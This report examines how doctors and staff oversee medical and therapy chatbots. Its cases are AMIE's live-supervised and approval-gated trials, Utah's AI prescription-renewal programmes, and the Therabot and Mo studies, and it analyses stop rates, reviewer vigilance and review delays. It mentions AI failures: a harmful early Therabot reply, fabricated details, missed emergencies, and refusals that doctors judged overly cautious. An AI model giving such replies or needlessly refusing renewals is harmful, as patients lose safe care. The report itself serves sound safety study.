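In a 2025 study at a Boston clinic, patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a medical chatbot built by Google, while a physician watched on a shared screen and could interrupt at any moment. Each physician watched only one conversation at a time, whereas a supervisor at Crisis Text Line may watch 20. Brodeur and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Schaekermann (2026) announced a peer-reviewed version that October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

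The physicians never stopped a chat. That is encouraging about AMIE, but it makes it harder to tell what the physicians' presence added.

### How the supervision worked

The clinic, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, is a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. The researchers invited adults who had booked an urgent-care visit, which here means a prompt appointment for a non-emergency problem. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a text chat with AMIE. It asked about their symptoms and medical history, summarised what they had said so they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor they were due to see then received the transcript and a summary.

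Seven internal medicine specialists shared the supervision. The patient and supervisor joined a video call, the patient shared their screen, and the supervisor kept their camera and microphone off during the AI chat. Supervisors had instructions to interrupt if they had an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the chat was causing the patient significant distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

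The clinical harm criterion leaves a lot to the supervisor's judgement, and Brodeur and colleagues say they kept the criteria flexible on purpose. Flexible criteria can cover dangers nobody foresaw, but they also make the number of stops depend partly on how worried a particular doctor has to be before interrupting.

AMIE's messages went straight to the patient, so a supervisor could not hold one back and could only limit what followed. Once the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer any concerns and correct anything AMIE had got wrong or made up. Like later review, this kind of debrief can correct errors only after they have reached the patient. But it happens within minutes, and the doctor has already read the conversation and doesn't need to track the patient down.

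The study began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned while staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the live supervision was working. They made no changes to the protocol. Combining the two kinds of oversight this way is sensible, because someone reading the transcript might find a danger that the supervisor missed. But ten chats are so few that a problem affecting one chat in 20 would be absent from the pilot about 60% of the time.

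### The three remarks

One hundred patients completed a chat. Three times, a supervisor made a remark to the patient "during or at the conclusion" of it. Brodeur and colleagues do not say which remarks came during the chat, but a reader can work out how soon each one was needed.

One supervisor asked about a patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. If the patient had been seriously ill, waiting up to five days for the visit could have been disastrous. Waiting for the debrief would have been safe in many emergencies, but not for a suspected stroke or heart attack. A supervisor who seriously suspected either would have had grounds to stop the chat.

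In another case, the supervisor clarified which developments would require emergency care. A patient needs such advice before getting worse, so waiting until the visit might again have been too late. But the patient did not need it during the chat, and a phone call later that day would probably have worked as well as the debrief.

The remaining remark corrected a date. AMIE had described a patient's operation as upcoming when it had already happened. The doctor at the visit could have corrected this, and the patient presumably knew when the operation was. There is some case for correcting it live, since a recent operation makes certain questions more important, such as whether the wound looks infected. If the error arose because AMIE lacked the current date, its developers might easily fix it for all patients by adding the date to its instructions.

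So two of the remarks could not safely have waited for the visit, but none clearly had to interrupt the chat. A doctor who read the transcript as soon as the chat ended could probably have made all three while the patient was still on the call. Three cases are a weak basis for a general rule, and there may have been more. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats.

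The visit was not a reliable way to catch mistakes. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the visits, and in 16 of these (27%) they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Two of the 100 patients never had the visit. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts, and state law did not allow the planned video appointment. Neither was harmed, but a correction left until the visit would not have reached them.

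Some shortcomings came to light only when doctors reviewed the transcripts later. Three doctors rated the transcript of each of the 98 patients who had both a chat and a visit, and no doctor rated a chat they had supervised. They judged that AMIE took an inadequate family history in four chats, an inadequate past medical history in two and an inadequate medication history in one. A reviewer with a finished transcript and a checklist can see that the AI never asked a question. The omission is harder to spot live because there is nothing on the screen to react to and the AI might still ask.

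Other errors became clear only after the visits. Eight weeks later, the researchers used patients' records to establish the final diagnoses and found that AMIE's list of possibilities had missed the diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases. A supervisor might have suspected some of these misses, but 46 of the 98 diagnoses needed a test to confirm them.

### What no stops in 100 chats can show

Suppose each chat independently has a probability *p* of needing to be stopped, and supervisors always notice when one does. The chance of no stops in 100 chats is then (1 − *p*)^100. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 37%, so a study of this size would often record no stops even if one chat in 100 were dangerous. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%.

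Under the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* independent attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is roughly 3/*n*. The Boston result is therefore compatible with any stop rate from zero to about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. If each had included a chat with AMIE, and the patients had resembled those in the study, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops.

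Even 3% may be too low a limit, because the researchers changed AMIE's underlying model halfway through. After 50 chats, they switched from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE was responding too slowly. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, and they may be right. But each model was used in only about 50 chats, so the upper limit for either one alone is about 6%.

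Ruling out rarer dangers takes far more work. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, a service would need about 3,000 chats in a row with none stopped. At half an hour of a doctor's time per chat, that would be 1,500 hours of watching.

Google also uses the number of interruptions by the safety supervisor as one measure of AMIE's safety (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). But that number also depends on what the supervisors notice. If they would catch only half the chats that needed stopping, the upper limit on the share of chats that were dangerous would double to about 6%.

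The later ratings are somewhat reassuring. For looking after the patient's welfare, 96 of the 98 transcripts got the top rating and none got an unfavourable one. However, each transcript's rating is the median of three doctors' ratings, so a danger that only one doctor saw would not show up in the results. The lowest of the three ratings would be more useful for a safety check. The raters also co-wrote the study, which Google's parent company funded.

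A doctor watched every patient's chat with AMIE, so no one can say how the chats would have gone unwatched. Patients knew the doctor was there, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged some from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make an AI's answers less safe. The study also had no controlled comparisons, so Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that they cannot say how well the arrangement works compared with ordinary care.

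The missing comparison also affects the finding that patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat. They answered that questionnaire after the debrief, so some of the improvement may have come from talking to a friendly doctor.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

After the study, five of the seven supervisors gave interviews. They found AMIE thorough and said that once a patient had got started, they could mostly just observe. They compared its ability to a resident's. Their mostly hypothetical concerns were that AMIE might misjudge an urgent case or encourage an anxious patient's fears about their health, and that doctors might come to rely on it too much.

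An overseer with nothing to do can easily stop paying attention. Scult and colleagues cite vigilance research that puts the limit of sustained attention at about half an hour, and the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that even one correct result from an AI can make people less alert. Reading a medical chat is a different kind of work, but the same probably applies, and AMIE's supervisors saw very few failures that might have kept them alert.

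Rare dangers are hard to catch even for someone who never gets tired. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 chats need stopping, and an overseer stops 9 of them but also stops 5% of the harmless chats, about 50. About 85% of the overseer's stops are then mistakes. Each mistake annoys a patient and embarrasses the overseer, who will understandably become more reluctant to interrupt.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many more dangerous chats the overseer misses because of this reluctance. In its standard model, each chat arouses some level of suspicion, and the overseer interrupts when that level passes a threshold. Suspicion is higher on average for dangerous chats, but it varies among both dangerous and harmless ones. If this overseer raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless chats get interrupted, mistaken interruptions fall from about 50 to 10. But the overseer then catches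 about 7 of the 10 dangerous chats instead of 9, despite being just as able to tell the two kinds apart.

Experience watching chats doesn't help supervisors much if danger rarely appears. The Boston supervisors watched an average of about 14 completed chats each. If one chat in 100 needed stopping, a doctor who watched 14 would have an 87% chance of never seeing one. A service could pay actors to play patients in danger and mix them in with real patients. This would give overseers practice and show how many dangers they notice, which the Boston study did not measure.

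Conditions in Boston also made it unusually easy for doctors to pay attention. Each doctor followed one patient at a time, with a modest number of chats spread over several months. Doctors had a strong reason to read each chat properly, because they knew they would discuss it with the patient a few minutes later. Someone who watched chats all day and never spoke to the users would probably miss more.

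### What the supervision cost

This arrangement required a doctor for every chat and a good deal of technical help. Patients had to log in with special passwords and allow microphone access and screen sharing, and supervisors had to talk some of them through it. Older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had longer medical histories and more medications to list. Reading a transcript later is much faster than watching live, because the reader doesn't have to wait for each answer.

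Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical trouble on their side or departures from the study protocol, five dropped out because the system failed, and two met the exclusion criteria during the chat.

These figures understate the problem because the supervision had already kept some people out. A doctor watched every completed conversation through screen sharing, which required a laptop or desktop computer, so nobody could take part by phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits in that period, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. The need for a computer was probably one reason for the difference.

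Brodeur and colleagues admit that the approach is resource-intensive, but suggest that it can serve as a "gold standard for safety oversight". Such caution made sense for a first study with real patients. It is not yet clear whether the approach protects patients better than having a doctor read the transcript immediately and then talk to them, and that alternative would be much cheaper.

### What the study says about vulnerable people

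The results are very limited evidence about people who are distressed or suicidal, because the researchers excluded patients with mental health complaints. They did so because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems, even in simulations. The exclusion made two of the stop criteria, harm to self or others and emotional distress, much less likely to come up. The absence of stops is therefore weakest as evidence about the dangers that matter most to a suicidal user.

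The exclusion did not work perfectly. One patient booked the visit for another reason, but during the chat it became clear that they wanted to talk about mental health. The researchers recorded this as an exclusion, not a safety stop. One case in 114 is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a service would see nearly 900 such cases in 100,000 chats. Another patient, who stayed in the study, had a final diagnosis in the category of depression and anxiety.

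Such people will use any medical chatbot, whatever its operators intend, because patients do not always give the real reason for an appointment in advance. In Boston, a doctor was already on the call when this happened. On an unsupervised service, the AI would have had to detect that the conversation had gone beyond what it was tested for and find someone to take over.

Clinic staff had also already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care, and AMIE did not send any of them to an emergency department. Its ability to recognise an emergency in a real patient is therefore still untested. AMIE might do better than OpenAI's health chatbot, which researchers tested 960 times using 60 written cases. In 52% of the true emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than doctors had agreed was necessary, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical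 emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

A service for people in crisis could not use the Boston stop criteria unchanged. The distress criterion covers only distress related to the AI interaction, but most people who confide in a chatbot at midnight are upset about something in their lives. The woman in the invented example would meet the self-harm criterion as soon as she mentioned ending her life. A Boston supervisor could then have turned on the microphone and talked to her, but on a service with nobody ready to take over, stopping the chat would leave her alone. The supervisors' worry about anxious patients is also hard to turn into a stop criterion, because an AI may feed someone's fears over many conversations without sending any one message that justifies an interruption.

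It is also unclear how openly a distressed person would talk with a doctor watching. The Boston patients had volunteered for a study about ordinary medical complaints, and fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Someone thinking about suicide might hide it from an unseen doctor, or might be relieved that one was there.

### Looser supervision since

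Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam call live oversight "one paradigm for maximizing patient safety". Google has also tried a version of AMIE that withholds its advice until a doctor approves it, but so far only with actors.

In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced plans for a larger study with real patients, a randomised trial across the United States with Included Health, a company that provides care online. The trial will compare the AI with standard clinical practice. They did not say in the announcement whether anyone would watch the chats live. Google has since said that the trial has launched.

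Included Health has already used looser oversight for its own AI assistant. In a seven-week pilot, it gave the assistant to half of its patients, and staff reviewed every clinical interaction daily. The company, which was assessing its own product, says that safety remained high and that unnecessary handoffs to staff for standard-risk questions fell by 65%. Daily review could come hours too late for someone in immediate danger.

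Video consultations may make later review harder, because reviewers can't skim a video as quickly as a transcript. Google has tested AMIE by video, again with actors. In the pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), an automated evaluation scored AMIE's perception and examination of the patient at 42.5% when it had only text and 70.4% when it had video and sound. An overseer would probably benefit from the extra information too, such as the facial expression of someone who insists they are fine.

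A trial that compares AI with ordinary care can show whether live oversight is worth its cost only if the researchers also vary the oversight among the patients who use the AI. They could randomly assign some chats to a doctor who watches live and others to a doctor who reads the transcript as soon as the chat ends, and give everyone the same debrief. If doctors made corrections in 3% of chats in one group and 1.5% in the other, the trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

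## An AI interviewer whose advice waits for a doctor's approval

The Boston doctors had to watch every chat with AMIE live, although it mostly asked questions. In July 2025, Google researchers published a version called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews the patient with no human present and leaves the doctor only the advice to check. It may not tell the patient what is wrong or what to do about it until a doctor has approved a written message, perhaps hours later.

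The restriction applies to what Vedadi and colleagues call individualised medical advice. This means either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test or a change of habits.

### From the first question to the doctor's approval

Three AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, divide the work. One of them, the dialogue agent, takes the patient's history. It starts broadly, with the main complaint and past illnesses. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what it knows. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help distinguish between them. It then gives the patient its summary to correct, invites questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

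The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply. It makes at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that it understood the worry but could not discuss specific possibilities yet.

After the chat, another agent writes a SOAP note and drafts a message to the patient. A SOAP note is a standard medical format that covers what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan).

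The doctor works in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten practising doctors and which shows the transcript beside the note and the draft message. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. If the doctor does nothing, the advice is not sent, so the doctor's review is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

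In this report's terms, only the AI's advice gets review before release. The rest of the conversation, including the AI's questions and anything it says to comfort the patient, gets later review, because a doctor sees it only after the patient has read it.

Medical advice and requests for information are sometimes hard to tell apart. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE dialogues for medical advice, they agreed 80% of the time. In the trial, AMIE told one actor that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could count as either.

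### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (both often treat patients under a doctor's supervision). All the interviewers had to withhold individual advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors rated the results.

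| Result | AI | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Messages the reviewer accepted, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

Each case had ten red-flag questions, which examiners considered important for detecting or ruling out serious conditions. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask all ten. They also warn against using the trial to judge how well the human groups work in real life. Medical students often learn to link their questions to possible diagnoses, and nobody had trained these doctors to interview patients while keeping the diagnosis to themselves, whereas an AI can follow an unfamiliar instruction without practice.

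Reviewing one of the AI's cases took about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a doctor had taken in an earlier study, so a doctor could review about 17 AI interviews in the time needed for ten consultations. The saving was modest partly because the AI wrote long notes that reviewers found tiring to read and edit. The bigger practical gain may be that the doctor and patient no longer have to be free at the same time.

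### When the doctor's edits made the diagnosis worse

Independent doctors also rated the diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits, to test whether the human check improved them. In the AI's 60 cases, the edits made diagnostic quality better in 4, worse in 13 and no different in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, chance would produce a split this uneven about 5% of the time. Edits improved 12 of the 60 cases from early-career doctors and 10 of the 60 from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

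The interception formula at the start of this report leaves out this problem, because it includes the errors that reviewers remove but not the ones they introduce. A reviewer who improves a weak interviewer's diagnoses can make a stronger interviewer's diagnoses less accurate. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all wrong diagnoses. If the AI is right 81.7% of the time, review lowers overall accuracy when the reviewer also changes more than 11% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones. For an interviewer who is right 53.3% of the time, as the early-career doctors were, that threshold is about 44%.

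Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons for caution. One is regression towards the mean, in which a diagnosis that got an unusually high rating partly by luck will tend to get a lower one the second time, even if the edit changed nothing important. The AI's diagnoses started with the highest ratings, so they were the most exposed to this effect. The reviewers also had no training in the task, and some may have edited with billing or other doctors in mind while the raters were thinking about the patient.

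Many edits had little to do with the diagnosis. Reviewers often shortened the AI's notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for preferring one diagnosis. Such cuts could lower a rating without affecting the patient. Reviewers also added urgent referrals and removed details the AI had made up. Their edits improved the advice about follow-up but generally made the choice of tests worse.

Even so, the raters considered the reviewers' decisions appropriate in only half of the AI's cases. In another 43.3% they thought the reviewer should have edited the message differently, and in 6.7% they thought there was not enough information to send one.

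These results undermine the assumption that a doctor's approval makes an AI's advice more accurate. They are weaker evidence about safety, because if one draft in 500 contained a dangerous error, a trial of 60 cases would probably include none. Catching that one error might be worth making some other notes slightly worse. A service that relies on this argument should test it by planting dangerous errors in some of the drafts reviewers check. It could also ask reviewers to give a reason before changing a diagnosis, which might prevent some of the harmful edits.

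Approval also makes a licensed doctor accountable for the advice, whether or not it is accurate. That accountability makes harm less likely only if it makes the doctor more careful.

### What a doctor cannot recover from the transcript

A doctor can correct some of the AI's mistakes by reading the chat transcript. In one case, the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could correct this if the patient mentioned the pain in the chat.

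If the AI didn't ask about the pain, the reviewer can't learn about it from the transcript. On average, the AI missed more than three of the ten red-flag questions. A reviewer may not notice a missing question, and one who does has to go back to the patient. In the cockpit, reviewers could do this only by requesting a follow-up consultation, and they later said they wanted more flexible ways to contact patients. A doctor who needs one answer may hesitate to arrange a consultation for it, so a button that sends the patient a single question could be one of the easiest improvements.

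K Health, which offers primary care online, largely avoids the problem by having a clinician talk to every patient. According to Vedadi and colleagues, its chatbot interviews the patient first, and a clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient directly. This takes more of the clinician's time, but the clinician can ask anything the chatbot didn't.

In Boston, a doctor was on the call and could notice if a patient dropped out. With guardrailed AMIE, the note and the draft message come after the conversation has ended, so a patient who leaves halfway is harder to help. A service would need a rule for sending unfinished chats to a person quickly, especially if the patient's last message mentioned chest pain.

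A reviewer also can't comfort someone who was frightened several hours ago. The actor who asked about cancer got a polite refusal, as the rules required. A real patient might lie awake until the doctor's message arrived. Actors preferred the AI to both human groups on measures such as empathy and putting the patient at ease, but they knew they weren't ill.

The ban on tailored recommendations needs an exception for emergencies. Read literally, it would stop the AI from telling a patient with signs of a heart attack to go to hospital now. A service that uses this design should let the AI give such instructions immediately, and accept that it will sometimes send people to hospital unnecessarily.

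### Which parts of a supportive conversation can wait

Much of what a mental health service tells people can wait for approval. A diagnosis of depression, a change of medication or a treatment plan will usually be as useful tomorrow morning as tonight, provided the person is safe in the meantime. A mistake in any of these can also affect someone for months.

Someone who tells a chatbot "I don't see the point of going on" usually needs a reply right away. If they hear nothing for an hour, they may conclude that nobody cares, so the delay can do harm even if the reply is excellent.

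AMIE's design works because a medical interview divides fairly well into questions and advice, which emotional support does not. In the invented case of the woman who lost her job, the message accepting her refusal to call the crisis line contained no diagnosis or treatment recommendation, so a guardrail that checks for medical advice would let it through. A guardrail for supportive conversations would also have to detect what a reply leaves out, such as another question about whether she is safe.

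Clinicians can approve some replies in advance. They could write a few messages for people who mention suicide, and the chatbot could send one immediately while it alerts a person. These messages cannot address the woman's particular reason for not calling, so they would help for a few minutes at most before someone has to join the conversation.

### Approval that relaxes over time in Utah

Prescription renewals are much better suited to approval before release. The patient is usually already taking the drug, and a request made a few days early can wait for a doctor. Utah has allowed Doctronic, a US company, to use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions, with supervision that loosens if the early results are good.

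The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025, sets out how the company's chatbot renews prescriptions. The chatbot checks the patient's identity, a photo of the prescription label or pill bottle, and an electronic prescription record. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any change in the patient's condition. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. The permitted drugs include common antidepressants.

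Utah has since approved other programmes with different thresholds. Legion Health's chatbot renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and newer "care pathway" pilots let an AI assess patients and recommend treatment for a narrow set of conditions, such as mild acne. The table combines the Doctronic agreement with the thresholds in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the office's summary of the Legion agreement.

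| Programme | A doctor approves every case first | Doctors review cases afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Originally the first 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group, plus the state's permission to advance | Next 1,000 patients, every renewal | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests; more than 98% agreement to advance | Next 1,000 requests; more than 99% agreement to advance | Random sample each month |
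| Care pathway pilots | Two doctors approve each prescription; at least 95% agreement and no missed mandatory handovers, over hundreds of cases | Weekly review | At least 10% a month |

The change to Doctronic's threshold was sensible. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, so 250 prescriptions would average about 1.3 per drug. A good record with allergy tablets is very weak evidence of how well the system would handle blood thinners.

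The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of operation, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Seven months into the partnership, doctors were still approving every renewal. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the state.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second doctor agreed with the AI in roughly two-thirds of the disputed cases.

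The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first doctor disputed, but apparently not the ones the first doctor approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. A bad renewal that the first doctor approved without reading it properly would count as a success. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

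Agreement with doctors is a limited measure of the AI. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it suggests that careful doctors often disagree about renewals. Legion's threshold allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests. Its list of drugs is narrower than Doctronic's, which should make agreement easier. But if its reviewers disagree with each other roughly as often as Doctronic's do, a good system could fail the test, and it would pass most easily if reviewers stopped looking closely.

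Reviewing 250 cases also cannot rule out rare dangers. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous renewals among 250 would still be compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%. The evidence also goes out of date when the company changes the system. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's clinical refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doctors would not have checked the tuned version's renewals, so the count should probably start again.

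When doctors review renewals afterwards, a patient may take the drug before a doctor sees an error, but a routine renewal often takes days or weeks to cause harm, and staff can phone the patient in that time. Fierce Healthcare describes this stage as a check on 10% of cases, whereas the signed agreement requires doctors to review them all. If five renewals in a month were dangerous, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Sampling can show whether the error rate is rising, but the chatbot's own checks and the pharmacist would have to stop most individual errors.

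In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic programme. It warned that people who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must demonstrate consistent safety before supervision is relaxed. That reply addresses the risk of wrong renewals better than it addresses the board's concern about missed assessments. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, makes a related point in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, where she says that patients who skip a visit lose a chance to get preventive care. A doctor could correctly approve every renewal for a patient who needs an examination and has not had one in two years.

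Legion's programme treats urgent and routine matters differently. Patients must be stable and must not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. If the AI detects suicidal thoughts or mania, it must hand the patient to a clinician immediately instead of adding the case to a queue. This safeguard depends on the AI recognising the danger. As long as a doctor approves every renewal, someone will read the cases the AI misses, but most of them may go unread once Legion moves to monthly samples.

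## Therabot and Mo: messages checked after they are sent

A chatbot that talks with distressed people at night can't wait for a doctor to approve every reply. Two teams have instead let an AI answer immediately and had people read all its messages soon afterwards. One team tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, and the other tested Mo, a medical chatbot from the French health insurer Alan.

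### Four weeks with a therapy chatbot

Therabot composes its own replies instead of choosing them from a script. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, said in Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that an early version, trained on posts from internet support forums, answered a message about depression with something like "I just want my life to be over." The team then wrote its own example conversations, based on treatments supported by good evidence, and trained Therabot on them.

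The trial appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly chose 106 to use Therabot, while the other 104 waited eight weeks for access. The app prompted the Therabot users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could then use it without prompts for another four.

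After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting group, on a scale from 0 to 27, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also fell more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the average fall in depression as 51%, but that figure does not subtract the waiting group's improvement, which at four weeks was about 43% as large as the Therabot group's.

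Participants rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, which the researchers consider similar to ratings of human therapists. Some checked in on the chatbot as they might on a friend, and use sometimes rose in the middle of the night, when few services have staff on duty.

### What happened when someone mentioned suicide

The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to the registration reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. Some participants still expressed suicidal thoughts, so the trial needed a crisis procedure even with screening at the start.

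A separate model checks what Therabot's users write for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence, and dangerous drug use or eating behaviour. When it detects a high risk, a red button flashes in the app and offers a direct connection to 911, 988 or Crisis Text Line. The alert also pages the research team, and a team member calls or texts the user to assess the danger, as Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. Therabot keeps talking in the meantime, even if the user ignores the button and the team's calls or texts.

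Jacobson defends this choice by arguing that someone in crisis may accept help only from the chatbot. Grow Therapy made the opposite choice for its coaching tool. In the system Scult and colleagues describe, a second language model monitors each conversation, and a serious concern pauses the chat, brings up crisis resources and alerts the client's therapist. Pausing stops the AI from making things worse, but it leaves the person alone until somebody responds. It therefore suits a service whose staff can respond within a minute or two better than one that relies on a therapist who may be asleep.

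If the woman who lost her job had been using Therabot, she would probably have seen the flashing button at 11:40, and a researcher would have tried to reach her soon after. She had said she couldn't face talking to a stranger, so a text might have worked better than a call.

### How soon somebody read the messages

Jacobson told Depresh Mode that the team monitored every message to and from Therabot in "near real-time". During the first half of the trial, he read nearly all of them himself and got little sleep. He said much the same to Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, but he didn't say in either interview how many minutes "near real-time" meant.

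Clinicians and researchers read the messages only after participants had received them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. This was live oversight if they read the messages while the participant was still chatting, and later review otherwise. Both probably happened, especially at night. A crisis alert shortened the delay by paging someone, but only if the model detected the danger.

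The reading itself was manageable. Participants sent about 26,000 messages, so if Therabot replied once to each, staff had about 52,000 to read. At ten seconds per message, that would take roughly 145 hours. Keeping one person on duty around the clock for eight weeks to read messages in near real time would take 1,344 hours, about nine times as long, and most of that time would be spent waiting for messages to arrive.

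### Thirteen corrections in 26,000 messages

According to a summary of Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 101 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so there was roughly one correction for every 2,000 user messages and one safety contact for every 1,750. With only 13 corrections, the underlying correction rate could plausibly be from one in 1,200 to one in 3,800.

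The problem looks larger per user than per message. There was about one correction for every eight users, and more than one correction or safety contact for every four, although some people may have needed several. At the same rates, a service with 10,000 users would need about 1,300 corrections and 1,500 safety contacts over a similar period.

Staff also did not contact people about every mediocre reply. Jacobson says that in tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of responses were consistent with good practice. If even 2% of replies in the trial fell short, that would be about 520 replies, or 40 for every one that staff corrected. Most were probably missed chances to ask a better question, which would not justify a phone call.

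Later papers contradict each other about these events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of a chatbot for students in group therapy, says that the Therabot trial noted no adverse events. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) counts the inappropriate medical advice as adverse events. It reviewed 21 studies of such chatbots and found that none defined "adverse event". Without a definition, researchers can record a bad reply that staff corrected in time as a harm or a near miss, or not record it at all. If they leave out corrected replies, a trial could look as though it never needed staff to check the messages.

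### Fifteen minutes to rate a message

Alan's members can send medical questions to a doctor through the company's app. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a three-week trial in autumn 2024, when Alan offered Mo to a random half of the patients whose questions were suitable. Of 1,566 conversations, 640 were unsuitable. Some of these concerned insurance, and others showed signs of mental distress, which Alan's rules reserve for humans. Of the 474 patients offered Mo, 340 accepted and 298 finished the conversation.

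A general practitioner (GP) had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes of it being sent. The GP could stop Mo at any time, and Mo never resumed once stopped. If the GP gave a message the lowest rating, it was hidden from the patient and the GP had to take over. After each conversation, the GP reviewed the whole exchange and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid 3. Lizée and colleagues say that the hidden messages did no harm. The GPs judged none of the 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, though they marked one as containing potentially dangerous inaccuracies. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 1%. The GPs who supervised the conversations also supplied the ratings, and five of the study's six authors work for Alan.

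Mo's side typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, so one exchange took about 80 seconds. With about four messages from Mo, a typical conversation could finish in five or six minutes, well before the fifteen-minute deadline for the first rating. The GPs may have worked much faster than required, but the deadline alone doesn't ensure that anyone sees a conversation while it is still going on. The compulsory message at the end did more to ensure that patients heard about errors.

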